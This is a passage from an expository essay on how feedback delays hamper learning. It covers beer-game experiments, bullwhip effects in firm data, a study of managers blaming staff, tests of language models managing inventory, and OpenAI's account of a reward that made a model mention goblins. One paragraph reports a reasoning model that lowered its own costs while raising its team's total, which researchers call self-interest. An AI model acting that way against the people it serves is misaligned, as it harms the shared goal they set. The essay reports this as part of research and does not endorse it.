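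The average cost fell from $372 in the first game to $153 in the eleventh and $91 in the twentieth. A player would pay $91 for keeping three and a half cases in stock all year, so the last games were very good. The players already had some experience when they started the first game, because they had to pass a 20-week practice round beforehand, which took them 3.4 attempts on average.

Half of the players thought aloud during games 1, 11 and 20. In the first game they talked mostly about their own stock and the orders coming in from the wholesaler, and mentioned the supply line 2.1 times on average. By the last game they mentioned it 6.6 times, while mentions of their own stock and backlog fell from 16.9 to 5.3. Remarks about planning ahead rose from 0.5 to 7. Only about ten people thought aloud, and players can talk about the supply line without giving it the right weight. Still, their remarks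 are more direct evidence of attention than an estimate of β from their orders.

Fu and Gonzalez argue that the players had learned something general, because they could not memorize the dates when demand changed. But the changes came in the same sizes and order in all 20 games. A player who remembers that demand will double, then halve, then halve again only has to notice when each change begins. The screen also showed what customers were ordering from the retailer, which gave players early warning. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from remembering the pattern, much as Paich and Sterman's students remembered the size of the market. A final game with a new pattern or a longer delivery time would have helped settle this, but the experiment did not include one.

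### Why the conclusions differ

| | Paich and Sterman | Fu and Gonzalez |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 122 | 20 |
| Games per player | 5 | 20 |
| Decisions per player | about 190 pairs | 1,040 |
| Changes between games | strength of the feedback | timing of demand |
| Player's effect on customer demand | strong | none |
| Main question | whether strong feedback does less harm after practice | whether costs fall with practice |

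Fu and Gonzalez's players had four times as many games and were still improving after the tenth, so five games may be too few to learn more than the obvious lessons. But their task was easier to learn, because customers ordered the same amounts whatever the player did. Many players in Sterman's investment game ended up ordering more to meet demand that their own orders had created, which could not happen in Fu and Gonzalez's task.

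The two experiments therefore address different questions. Fu and Gonzalez attribute to Sterman the claim that people cannot learn to handle a delay at all, and their results are strong evidence against it. But they didn't vary the length of the delay or the strength of the feedback, so their results can't show whether practice makes a difficult system as manageable as an easy one.

A whole game also took little real time in both experiments, so players saw even the late consequences of their decisions before they started again from the same position, an advantage that managers rarely have.

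### A better strategy that pays later

Experience can even lead people away from the better strategy if that strategy looks worse at first. In *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, Rahmandad and Gary (2023) studied this problem with a simulated service firm.

*Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, a 2018 conference summary, describes an experiment in which the player decides how well to pay staff and how to organize their work. The "low road" of low pay and simple, standardized jobs cuts costs almost immediately. The "high road" of better pay and more demanding work costs money up front and pays off later, but in the end it is 50 percent more profitable.

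The experimenters recruited 859 people online, of whom 249 passed a strict test of attention and understanding and finished the task attentively. Each ran the firm for four training rounds of 24 quarters and then chose a final strategy. Players who had trained with long delays chose lower pay and simpler work, and their strategies earned significantly less. Random noise in the results also reduced earnings when delays were short, but made little difference when delays were long. Delay, noise and personal characteristics such as age and education together explained only 7 percent of the variation in earnings.

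Rahmandad and Gary found that longer delays led experienced managers, too, to favor quick returns. The managers also trusted their existing beliefs more than other participants did, so they did worse when those beliefs did not fit the simulated firm. A delay makes a mistaken belief harder to correct because the evidence against it arrives late, and the manager may attribute it to something she did later.

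With a long delay, 24 quarters provide less evidence about the high road, so a careful learner might reasonably choose the quick strategy, which she has seen work. But missing information can't fully explain poor results in such tasks. *What makes dynamic strategic problems difficult?* (Rahmandad, Denrell and Prelec, 2021) reports a series of experiments designed to separate rational learning from other causes. People did poorly even when they had complete information.

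### How trial and error goes wrong

Suppose a plant manager divides 100 hours of work a week among improving the production process, maintaining the machines and making the product. Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, in *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, use this example to explain a simulation in which output depends on three activities:

output = a^(1/2) × b^(1/3) × c^(1/6)

Let *a* be the hours spent on improvement, which take ten weeks to have an effect, and let *b* and *c* be the hours spent on the other two activities, which work immediately. The best division is 50, 33 and 17 hours, which gives an output of 36.4. The manager currently uses 30, 40 and 30. She tries the best division for three weeks, dislikes the results and goes back to the old one. The formula gives these outputs:

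| Weeks | Division of hours | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | old | 33.0 |
| 1–3 | best | 28.2 |
| 4–10 | old | 33.0 |
| 11–13 | old | 42.6 |
| From 14 | old | 33.0 |

Output drops as soon as she tries the best division and recovers as soon as she abandons it, before the extra improvement work has brought any benefit. When the benefit arrives in week 11, she is using the old division again, so she credits the old division. For three weeks it even seems to produce more than the best division ever could, because she is benefiting from her earlier improvement work while spending few hours on more of it.

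Moving hours out of improvement would mislead her just as badly, because output would rise at once and the damage would appear ten weeks later. Rahmandad and colleagues studied the problem because real factory managers had been misled in the same way.

They then simulated four kinds of learner. The simplest repeats whatever has produced high output. Another tries small changes and keeps those that help, and a third looks for correlations between each activity and output. The most sophisticated learner is given the form of the formula and only has to estimate the exponents. Without a delay, all four reached between 94 and almost 100 percent of the best output within 240 periods.

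Next, the researchers delayed the effect of the most important activity by up to 16 periods, while the learners still assumed it was immediate. At the longer delays, all four averaged less than the 74.5 percent of the best output that a manager would get by picking a division at random and never changing it. Many stopped searching because they concluded that a poor division was the best they could find. Knowing the form of the formula didn't prevent this, because the learner matched each week's output with the wrong week's decisions.

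Misjudging the delay caused the damage. *Effects of feedback delay on learning* (Sterman, Rahmandad and Repenning, 2009) reports that all four kinds of simulated learner find the best division if they judge the delay correctly. The simulated learners could not discover their mistake because they never questioned their assumption about the delay, but a real manager might.

Delay causes another difficulty when success depends on a sequence of steps. Rahmandad (2008), in *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning*, simulated organizations that choose one of three actions in each period. The best strategy is to invest for several periods, earning nothing, and then collect a payoff. Each organization remembers its recent actions perfectly and judges an action by that action's immediate payoff plus half the value of the best action available next.

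Credit for a payoff therefore moves backward one step at a time. The first time the organization completes the sequence, only the final step gains value. The last investment gains value the second time, and the investment before it the third time. Meanwhile, other sequences may bring smaller payoffs sooner, so the organization often abandons the early steps before they receive any credit.

In Rahmandad's simulations, each extra period of delay multiplies the time an organization needs to settle on a strategy by about 2.6. The fitted curve rises from 28 periods for a delay of one to about 3,500 for a delay of six. The number of possible histories triples with each extra period, so the organization tries most of them only rarely. In a sample of ten organizations with a delay of four periods, only one had found the best strategy after 40,000 periods.

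Most organizations did find it when they spent the first 60 percent of the simulation trying actions at random. With a delay of four periods, 96 percent succeeded, and with a delay of six, 84 percent did. But this took 2,400 periods of random choices with the shorter delay and 14,400 with the longer one. Few real organizations could survive that.

Old beliefs were also hard to replace. Rahmandad let organizations learn for 2,000 periods and then changed which actions paid off. Fewer than 1 percent found the new best strategy in the next 2,000 periods, even when the organizations noticed the change and became as willing to experiment as new ones. The managers in Rahmandad and Gary's study had a similar problem with beliefs from their own experience.

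### Help for the learner

People can't practice for thousands of rounds, so they may need help to learn faster. In a second experiment, Fu and Gonzalez removed most of the numbers from the beer game screen. Another 20 people saw only their own stock or backlog, their supply line, the wholesaler's orders and the demand at the retailer.

Players with the simpler screen had an average cost of $218 in their first game, compared with $372 for those who saw everything. By about the tenth game the advantage had disappeared, and in the twentieth the two groups paid $86 and $91. Fu and Gonzalez conclude that beginners struggle mainly because they don't know which information matters.

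This could partly explain the poor early results in the product game, whose screen listed 19 variables. Atkins and colleagues' concern about tables of numbers applies less here, because the students were used to spreadsheets and could graph any variable.

Telling people the best rule can also help. Croson and colleagues' players ordered more steadily once they knew it, but they did not clearly give the supply line more weight.

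Paich and Sterman recommend teaching people to map the feedback in a system and to alternate between playing and reflecting. That may well be good advice, but their own students already had some of this help. They were taking a class on feedback systems and kept a graded log of their strategies and results. They still came to rely on their memory of how big the market had been.

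## Evidence from firms and industries

Managers have advantages that the players in these experiments lacked, such as more time to decide, staff to gather information and software to keep track of orders. But Sterman pointed out in 1987 that their information is often out of date or contradictory, and that they have many decisions to make besides how much to order.

He did find the broad laboratory pattern in American production figures from 1947 to 1987. Output of consumer goods, intermediate goods and primary materials rose and fell with the business cycle, and the swings were larger and later in industries farther from the consumer. Later studies of individual industries and firms found more mixed results.

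### Which industries amplify demand

Cachon, Randall and Schmidt (2007), in *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect*, compared the variance of the goods flowing into an industry with the variance of its sales. An industry shows a bullwhip effect if its inflow varies more than its sales. In monthly US data from 1992 to 2006, wholesale industries showed the effect, but retail industries generally did not, and neither did most manufacturing industries.

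Seasons account for much of this. A toy maker knows that sales will peak in December and can spread production over the year, so its production varies less than its sales. *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray and Mendelson, 2012) reports that 39 of the 75 industries showed a bullwhip effect in the raw data, compared with 61 after Cachon and colleagues removed seasonal variation. The second figure is the fairer comparison with the beer game, which has no seasons.

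Bray and Mendelson studied individual firms, using quarterly accounts of more than 4,000 public US companies from 1974 to 2008. They subtracted the variance of demand from the variance of orders and expressed the difference as a percentage of the variance of demand.

| Sector | Mean bullwhip effect | Part due to predictable seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | −3.2% | −12.5% |
| Wholesale | 17.8% | −3.6% |
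| Manufacturing | 19.6% | −3.9% |
| Mining, oil and gas | 10.0% | −1.8% |
| All firms | 15.8% | −5.0% |

About 65 percent of the firms amplified demand, and the rest smoothed it or passed it on unchanged. Firms differed greatly from one another, as players did. The average amplification was modest compared with the laboratory. In Croson and Donohue's experiment with hidden stocks, the variance of orders grew by 20 to 160 percent at each position. The comparison is rough because those players ordered one product each week, while the accounts cover all of a firm's products over three months.

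Combining firms' data can hide the bullwhip effect. One firm's sudden increase in orders may coincide with another's cut, so the two partly cancel out, but seasonal swings do not cancel because they hit all firms at the same time. When Bray and Mendelson combined their firms into increasingly broad industries, the mean bullwhip effect fell from 15.8 percent to 5.5, then 1.2, and finally −1.7. Aggregation is probably not the only reason the two studies differ. Bray and Mendelson measured variation in levels, whereas Cachon and colleagues measured variation in growth rates. When Bray and Mendelson applied their measure to Cachon and colleagues' industry data, they got a mean of about 11 percent.

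### Days, months and quarters

The result also depends on the length of the period each data point covers. Suppose a shop sells one bottle of vinegar a day and orders seven every Monday. Its orders vary in daily data but are constant in weekly data, while its sales are constant in both.

In *On empirically estimating bullwhip effects*, Yao, Duan and Huo (2021) collected seven months of daily data on 487 products from 71 stores of a Chinese supermarket chain. They divided the variance of the stores' orders by the estimated variance of customer demand. A ratio above 1 indicates a bullwhip effect.

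| Length of period | Variance of orders / variance of demand |
|---|---|
| One day | 7.70 |
| One week | 1.55 |
| Two weeks | 1.09 |
| Four weeks | 0.66 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that totaling data over longer periods masks the bullwhip effect. *Masking the bullwhip effect in retail* reports similar masking when researchers combine weekly figures into monthly ones. But some of what disappears may be ordinary batching, as with the vinegar, and batching is not the problem in the beer game. The shortage alone lasted about 21 weeks in that game, so a similar swing should still be visible in four-week totals. The seven months of supermarket data contain only seven complete four-week periods, too few to show whether such swings occurred.

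The choice between monthly and quarterly data seems to matter less, perhaps because monthly totals have already removed most of the batching. Bray and Mendelson's measure gave 11.1 percent for Cachon and colleagues' data with single months, 11.5 percent with two-month periods and 12.6 percent with quarters. However, there is no standard correction. Ma, Huo and Duan (2024) find in *Effects of time aggregation, product aggregation, and seasonality in measuring bullwhip ratio* that a longer period can raise the ratio, lower it or leave it unchanged.

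### Shortages and gluts after 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic gave supply chains a much larger shock than the one in the beer game. Early in the pandemic, many firms had too much stock, and some suppliers far from the consumer received almost no orders. Demand then rebounded, and in 2022 IMD, a business school, reported that supply chain managers were ordering twice and overstocking.

A glut of computer chips soon followed the shortage. Hutcheson's *Was the 2021 chip shortage real?* compares chip consumption with the size of the world economy. That ratio peaked in 2021, and Hutcheson expected it to return to its 2019 level in 2023. He estimates the total excess at 22 percent of chip sales from 2020 to 2022. Saricioglu, Erol Genevois and Cedolin (2025), in *Impact of COVID-19 on The Bullwhip Effect Across U.S. Industries*, found that the pandemic strengthened the bullwhip effect in the United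 States, though industries responded differently.

The sequence of shortage, heavy ordering and glut resembles the pattern in the beer game. In this case, though, customers did change what they bought, so a manager who blamed outside events was at least partly right. Buyers may also have placed duplicate orders because suppliers were rationing goods, which can cause the same glut as losing track of orders already placed.

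### What the accounts leave out

Company accounts lack some of the figures that Sterman used to estimate β. Bray and Mendelson used the cost of goods sold in place of demand. They used production, calculated from that cost and the change in inventory, in place of orders. They had no record of what managers expected to sell or what was still on order, so they could not test whether managers gave the supply line too little weight.

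Firms can also produce a large bullwhip effect without making a mistake. Bray and Mendelson show mathematically that a firm following its best policy may amplify changes in demand if having the wrong amount of stock costs it more than uneven production does. A firm that simply keeps one month's sales in stock also amplifies these changes, because it has to order more than it sells while sales are growing. *Inventories, Demand Shocks Propagation and Amplification in Supply Chains* (2022) finds that industries add to their inventories when demand grows, and that this response is up to six times as large six production steps away from the consumer as it is one step away. Results from the beer game would lead us to expect this pattern, but a chain of firms that each keep a month's sales in stock would also produce it.

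Conversely, a small bullwhip effect can hide a mistake, because a firm might overreact to surprises but also smooth out seasonal swings, and the two could cancel out in the total. Bray and Mendelson's later study of carmakers, *Disentangling Production Smoothing from the Bullwhip Effect* (2013), explains that the usual measure combines amplification and smoothing. When they measured the two separately, they found that the carmakers smoothed production significantly.

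Trends over time are just as ambiguous. The mean bullwhip effect in the firms Bray and Mendelson studied fell by a third between 1974–1994 and 1995–2008, as information technology became cheaper. Better software may have helped managers keep track of their supply lines, but it may also have improved their forecasts, which would reduce the bullwhip effect even if they had always accounted for outstanding orders.

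Croson and colleagues ruled out the rational causes in the laboratory, but nobody can do so for a whole industry. To come close, researchers would need each firm's forecasts and outstanding orders for each product.

### Orders that competitors cannot see

Sterman doubted that managers make the players' mistake in its simplest form, calling it "not credible" that individual managers forget what they have on order. He thought instability in the real economy comes from a supply line spread among competitors who know little about one another's plans. He listed farm commodities, commercial construction, machine tools and electronic components among the most unstable markets. In all of these, investments take a long time to complete, and no competitor knows everything the others have started.

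This can happen even if no firm forgets its own orders. Suppose ten firms see a market shortage of 100 units, and delivery takes four months. Each month, every firm subtracts its own outstanding orders from the shortage and orders a tenth of the remainder.

| Month | Shortage in the market | Each firm's own orders outstanding | Each firm's new order | All new orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
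| 2 | 100 | 10 | 9 | 90 |
| 3 | 100 | 19 | 8.1 | 81 |
| 4 | 100 | 27.1 | 7.3 | 73 |

The first month's orders would have covered the whole shortage, but by the time they arrive, the firms have ordered 344 units. Each firm fully accounts for its own outstanding orders (β = 1), yet the industry behaves like a single manager with α = 1 and β = 0.1. With n such identical firms, the industry's β is 1/n.

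Real firms are not necessarily this naive. A firm that expects its rivals to react to the same shortage can order less, but it doesn't know how much they will order. If they also order less, it loses sales. Its problem is then closer to coordination risk than to a failure to understand delays.

Publishing everyone's outstanding orders should help if missing information is the cause, but most players of the capital-investment game had this information and made no clear use of it. Sterman called for field research on whether managers have such information, get it in time and notice it.

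### How managers came to blame their staff

Production figures also don't show what managers think went wrong. Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, investigated this in a US carmaker's division that designs and makes electronic components. They compared two improvement programs led by the same executive. One cut the time needed to make a product from about 15 days to less than one. The other was meant to speed up product development but missed most of its objectives.

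Repenning carried out 64 interviews with 56 people, from executives to machine operators. He and Sterman checked these accounts against company records and observations of daily work, and the people interviewed reviewed the written cases. The two researchers then drew cause-and-effect diagrams of individual episodes and merged them into one model, a diagram of feedback loops. They did not fit equations to the data.

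In the model, managers whose output falls short can do one of two things. They can press people to work harder, which raises output immediately. Or they can give people time to find and remove the causes of defects, such as a dull cutting tool. This lowers output at first and pays off later. Pressure can then lead to blame as follows:

1. Output falls short, and managers suspect a lack of effort. They can see people working just before a product appears, but a fault in the process may be hidden and may have begun much earlier.
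2. The managers demand more output. People who are already fully occupied can deliver it only by skipping maintenance, training and improvement work.
3. Output rises at once. The managers see the increase but not the skipped work, so they conclude that their staff had been holding back.
4. Faults accumulate, and weeks or months later output falls again. By then much else has changed, and the managers think that people have slacked off once more.
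5. The managers increase the pressure and monitor people more closely. Staff who cannot meet all the demands start to hide their shortcuts. When managers discover this, they have real grounds for distrust.

Repenning and Sterman call the decline in steps 2 to 4 a *capability trap*, because less improvement work leads to more defects, which leave even less time for improvement. They call the managers' false belief a *self-confirming attribution error*. The managers learn from experience, but the results of their own policy mislead them.

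The damage can stay hidden for a long time because faults are a stock. If workers remove ten faults a month and five new ones appear, managers can cut improvement work by a third and the number of faults will still fall. The cut seems to have done no harm, so managers may cut again. Faults begin to pile up only when workers remove fewer than five a month.

The interviews contain examples of several steps. When one project manager fell behind, his boss made him call every hour with a status report. The team was already working around the clock and soon solved the problem, which apparently convinced the boss he had been right to step in. In the factories, managers judged supervisors daily on how busy they kept their workers. Some supervisors built secret stocks of parts so they could run a line at 800 units when the schedule called for 700. The extra stock raised costs and delayed the discovery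 of defects, and managers responded by watching more closely. Engineers called their weekly project review the "liar's club" because everyone claimed to be on schedule.

Senior managers blamed undisciplined engineers for the failure in product development, and one suggested that the problem lay in Western culture. The engineers said they had no time. They had to learn the new process on top of their old work, and their managers would excuse almost anything except a late product.

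Repenning and Sterman attribute the different outcomes mainly to the delays. Making a product never took more than a month, so the factories saw results within months and could use the time they saved for further improvements. Development projects took more than three years, so the executive would have had to defend the lost output for years before he could show results.

This explanation is hard to test with only two programs. The product development program had other handicaps, including late computers, incompatible software and unproven technology in its first project. The evidence for blame is also uneven. Factory managers said little about whom they had blamed before their program succeeded. Product development managers spoke openly, but their program had few performance figures, so nobody could check whether pressure had first raised output and later lowered it. The engineers also had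 an interest in blaming the schedule.

Repenning and Sterman acknowledge that they studied a single organization and that people may remember events differently once they know the outcome. They also built their model from the same two cases it explains. Others can test the model's predictions that managers are more likely to fall into the trap when improvement takes longer to show results, when more things change in the meantime, and when people and machines have less time to spare. The experiment with the simulated service firm partly supports the first prediction, because long delays led players to favor quick returns, but it did not examine whether players blamed their staff.

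## AI models playing the beer game

An experimenter can repeat a beer game with a language model any number of times under identical conditions, which is impossible with a real firm. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), describes teams in which copies of the same model play all four positions. The comparison group was more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played the game in teams.

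*InvAgent* (2024) was an early system of language models that manage inventory together, and *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025) gave the players of the beer game different attitudes to risk. Long and colleagues later used a similar setup but repeated identical games many times. Each week, the model received a short text with its stock, its backlog, the incoming order, its own last order and its last delivery. It replied with the number of cases to order.

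### Costs by model

| Average cost of a 20-week game | No help | Customer demand shown | Budget limit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11,743 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,383 | 4,351 | – |
| Students | 3,207 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,765 | 1,608 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,559 | 1,235 | 1,063 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 728 | 678 | 708 | 652 |

Without help, GPT-4o mini incurred about twice the costs that the students did, and Llama 3.3 incurred almost four times as much. GPT-5 mini's costs were 33 percent lower than the students', and Qwen-3 4B's were 77 percent lower.

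The students' average is a poor standard because a few teams did very badly. It covers 11 teams with costs from 696 to 8,785 and leaves out a twelfth, whose cost was 208,920. The median team's cost was 1,735, which is lower than GPT-5 mini's average. But that average includes the model's bad games, so GPT-5 mini probably played about as well as a typical team. Qwen-3 4B's average cost was lower than the costs of all but one of the 11 teams.

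Long and colleagues credit the newer models' ability to reason, or work through intermediate steps before answering. The best result is weak evidence for this because the paper's text attributes it to Qwen-3 4B, but the detailed results table lists the same figures under Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, an older model without built-in reasoning.

The prompt also tells the model that it is playing the Beer Distribution Game. The model may have learned from its training text that customers raise their order once and then keep it steady, which first-time players don't know. The older models had presumably learned about the game too, but they still did badly.

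Small changes in the prompt's wording also affected costs. When GPT-4o mini was told to minimize the weighted average of backlog and holding costs instead of the total cost, its cost fell by 44 percent. Long and colleagues call the effect on newer models negligible, but in their figures, costs rose by 22 percent for GPT-5 mini and 70 percent for Qwen-3 4B. The 22 percent increase could be due to chance.

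### Identical games, different orders

The ordinary bullwhip effect appears within a single game, but Long and colleagues define an *agent bullwhip* across many runs of an identical game. They calculate the variance of orders across runs for each position and week. An agent bullwhip exists if this variance increases up the supply chain or over time at the same position.

Researchers found both kinds of growth in 30 games played by Qwen-3 4B with the same prompt and customer demand. In week 15, for example, the retailer's orders hardly differed between runs, while those of the distributor and factory differed widely. The pattern persisted when customers ordered four cases every week, so changes in demand cannot have caused it.

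The differences in orders led to large differences in cost:

| 25-week games, 30 runs each | Average cost | Standard deviation, % of average | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 52 | 8,912 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45 | 8,644 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26 | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B with a budget limit | about 1,240 | 12 | about 1,570 |
| Qwen-3 4B after training | 952 | 13 | 1,353 |

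The student teams were even less consistent. The standard deviation of their costs was about 90 percent of the average, even with the worst team excluded. But each student team consisted of different people, whereas the model was the same every time.

Small differences between runs can grow even if every player counts all the beer on order. Long and colleagues prove this for a simplified chain in which each player orders the difference between a target and everything in stock or on order, so β is 1. The target is θ times the player's forecast, plus a random error with variance σ². A player who sets her target one case too high orders one extra case that week and one fewer the next. Each error thus affects two orders, so the retailer's orders have a variance of 2σ² across runs.

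The wholesaler treats the retailer's errors as news about demand, revises his forecast and adds errors of his own. At position k, counting from the retailer, the result is

variance across runs ≥ 2σ² × (1 + Γ + … + Γ^(k−1)), with Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

where λ is the weight of the latest order in the forecast. With a three-week delay, θ is typically 4. If λ is 0.2, Γ is about 3.3, and the factory's variance is at least 50 times the retailer's. Even if the players hardly ever revise their forecasts, the factory's variance is about four times the retailer's, because the errors of all four positions add up. An agent bullwhip is therefore not evidence that a model neglects the supply line.

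### Taking a vote

A common remedy for inconsistent answers is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues did this for every order, first with 10 answers and then with 100. The orders still varied widely between runs, and using the median answer instead gave similar results.

The researchers' mathematical model explains the variation between runs better than their conclusion that the AI models follow a poor ordering policy. In the mathematical model, voting makes each error smaller without eliminating it, and the supply chain then amplifies what remains. A poor policy, such as overreacting to backlogs or neglecting beer in transit, could explain the high costs, but if applied consistently it would produce the same orders in every run.

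### Budget limits and training

The simplest remedy that worked was to limit each player's spending to a fixed amount, so that a model that ran out of beer could not respond with an enormous order. In the 20-week games, the limit cut costs by 25 percent for GPT-5 mini and 41 percent for Llama 4 Maverick, but only 3 percent for Qwen-3 4B. In the longer games, it cut Qwen-3 4B's average cost by 22 percent and its highest cost by 45 percent.

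The experimenters knew total customer demand in advance and set the limit at twice that amount, whereas a firm would have to guess future demand. Long and colleagues acknowledge that a limit set too high offers little protection, and one set too low can prevent a sensible response to a real increase in demand.

Long and colleagues got even better results by training a model with *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a model so that it repeats successful decisions. The model played several games in parallel. For each order, the method added up the costs from that week to the end of the game and compared the total with those for the same position and week in the other games. It then made orders followed by lower costs more likely.

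Unlike the simulated learners described earlier, this method takes the delay into account. It scores each order by all the costs that follow. The score is imprecise because later orders also affect those costs, but the errors should average out over many games.

Long and colleagues tried four kinds of reward. The one behind their main results counts only the costs of the player's own position, although they describe the method as learning from the cost of the whole system. The four positions shared one model, so it learned from the experience of all of them. When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each position on its own costs, the teams did worse than without any training. Sharing a model may help because it trains each player alongside partners who follow the same rule, which should reduce coordination risk.

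The model trained on random demand and then did well in the standard game, so it had not just memorized the test.

### Do models neglect the supply line?

Telling every player what customers were currently ordering lowered costs for all four models tested this way. Long and colleagues report, without giving figures, that showing players stocks or beer in transit helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. People in the earlier experiments also made little use of a supply line they could see, but the result for the models doesn't show how much weight they gave the supply line.

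None of these studies reports an estimate of β for a language model. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It had DeepSeek and GPT models play 20-week games with random demand and used Croson and Donohue's method to analyze their orders. The models gave the supply line significantly less weight than the stock in all 24 setups, including those in which every player was a reasoning model (DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5). The paper doesn't report the size of the difference, so β could be close to zero or not far below 1.

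Reasoning models still played better. A team of DeepSeek-R1 players incurred 35 percent lower costs than a team of DeepSeek-V3 players, and GPT-5's costs were 12 percent lower than GPT-4.1's. These comparisons are cleaner than the one between Qwen and the other models because each pair comes from the same developer. Croson and colleagues' students likewise improved in some conditions while still underweighting the supply line. Better reasoning might lead to gentler corrections or better forecasts, but Jiang and colleagues don't report which.

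When Jiang and colleagues put one reasoning model in a team of weaker models, in any position except retailer, its own costs fell but the team's total rose. They call this self-interest. But each model was instructed to "minimize the cost" without being told whose, so the reasoning model may have been following one reading of its instructions.

*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) does report a "β", but it measures the bullwhip effect, the variability of orders at one position divided by that at the position below it. All five models tested amplified orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite amplified them most, with ratios of 19 and 29, although it had been the best of the five at a one-period ordering task with no delay to manage. Evidently, a model's success at a single decision does little to predict how it will handle a series of decisions with delayed effects.

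Most of these games involve coordination risk. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) avoids it by using 1,320 tasks in which one player manages one product. The study tested Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini against a standard formula that sets a stock target from past demand. The models detected sudden changes in demand and orders that never arrived, which the formula could not. But they sometimes lost track of goods in transit, and the formula did better when delivery times were long and fixed.

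Combining the model with the formula worked best. On a scale where higher is better, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.49 alone, the formula scored 0.45, and Gemini scored 0.54 when it was given the formula's recommendation and could override it. In a classroom experiment with 69 people on three of the tasks, this combination scored 0.48 by itself and 0.53 when a person made the final decision. Baek and colleagues found that people helped most when the model had misinterpreted the situation, for instance by failing to detect a lost order.

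### Models as substitutes for people

Researchers could use language models as cheap experimental subjects if the models made the same mistakes as people for the same reasons. The evidence so far is discouraging. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) repeated Croson and Donohue's experiment with 11 models that do not use built-in reasoning. In the original experiment, orders became steadier when players could see everyone's stock. In the new study's main analysis, only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini reproduced this effect. With GPT-4, retailers and wholesalers ordered more steadily, but distributors and factories ordered more erratically.

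The results also depend on the setup. DeepSeek-V3 benefited from shared information in Jiang and colleagues' experiment but not in Zhang and colleagues'. Jiang's team ran 32 games of 20 weeks per condition, while Zhang's team ran 11 games of 48 weeks and used different prompts.

Models may reproduce an average effect without reproducing the variety of human behavior. Jiang and colleagues' models ordered far less erratically than people in comparable experiments, where a few players placed enormous orders. None of these studies reports asking the models what caused the swings, so it is unknown whether they would blame the customers, as most of Sterman's players did.

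### Imitation or the structure of the task

A language model could underweight the supply line because it learned from text by people who do the same. It could also do so because only stock and backlog have an immediate cost, which makes the mistake easy.

Jiang and colleagues have some evidence for the second explanation. They also trained two kinds of players by reinforcement learning without a language model, so neither had processed any human text. Both amplified orders and gave the supply line too little weight. A simple formula that subtracts incoming shipments did neither, so the statistical test does not detect neglect in every player.

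This does not rule out imitation in language models, since two systems can make the same mistake for different reasons. The trained players may also have needed more practice or a better reward. Long and colleagues trained a small language model, which greatly lowered its costs in the same game and made it steadier, but they did not measure whether it gave the supply line more weight afterward.

The models in these experiments are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so their results are a poor guide to how current models would play. In some newer work, models write an ordering rule instead of placing each order. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026), gpt-5.6-sol wrote one such rule. It predicts how much usable stock will remain just before a new order arrives, adjusts for uncertainty, and orders the shortfall from a target. The prediction includes orders already on the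 way, so the rule accounts for the supply line.

*Agentic Discovery of Simple Symbolic Inventory Policies* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes changes to an inventory rule and a program fits the rule's numerical parameters. In one illustration, the rule gives the most recent order a weight of 1.5, so the best weight for part of a supply line can exceed 1 in some tasks.

These results suggest that a capable model can work out how to treat goods in transit, but it might not do so when placing orders week after week. A program that applies a written rule avoids this problem. It also always places the same order in the same situation, so it cannot start an agent bullwhip.

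*STOCKTAKE* (2026) is a newer test of whether a model's orders reflect the information it has identified. Each week, the model must explain its decision in a few sentences before the simulation continues. Comparing these explanations with the orders could show whether a model that mentions the goods in transit orders less because of them.

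## When training decisions show their effects months later

People who train AI models may not learn how their choices of data and rewards affected a model's behavior until they are already training the next one. OpenAI and Anthropic have described several faults that they discovered late, the best documented of which is a habit of mentioning goblins.

### The goblins

ChatGPT once had an optional "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI had trained with a reward for playful language. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that this reward also favored answers that mentioned goblins and other creatures. Nobody had intended this effect, and OpenAI took months to discover it.

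| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Users complain that the newly launched GPT-5.1 is oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checks for verbal tics and finds that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" has risen by 175 percent since the launch. The increase does not seem alarming. |
| March 2026 | With GPT-5.4, employees and users notice an even bigger increase. A new analysis links the goblins to the Nerdy personality, which OpenAI retires in the middle of the month. |
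| By late April 2026 | OpenAI has found that the reward is the cause, removed it and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 was in training before OpenAI knew the cause, and employees who test it notice the goblins immediately. OpenAI adds an instruction to the model's prompt to suppress them. |

OpenAI found the cause by looking at where the goblins appeared. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, so goblins were about 78 times as common there as elsewhere. OpenAI reasoned that if the model had picked up a fashion from the internet, the goblins would have been spread more evenly. It had tested and rejected an open-loop explanation, which few players of the beer game did. It then compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the Nerdy reward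 gave higher scores to the answers with creature words.

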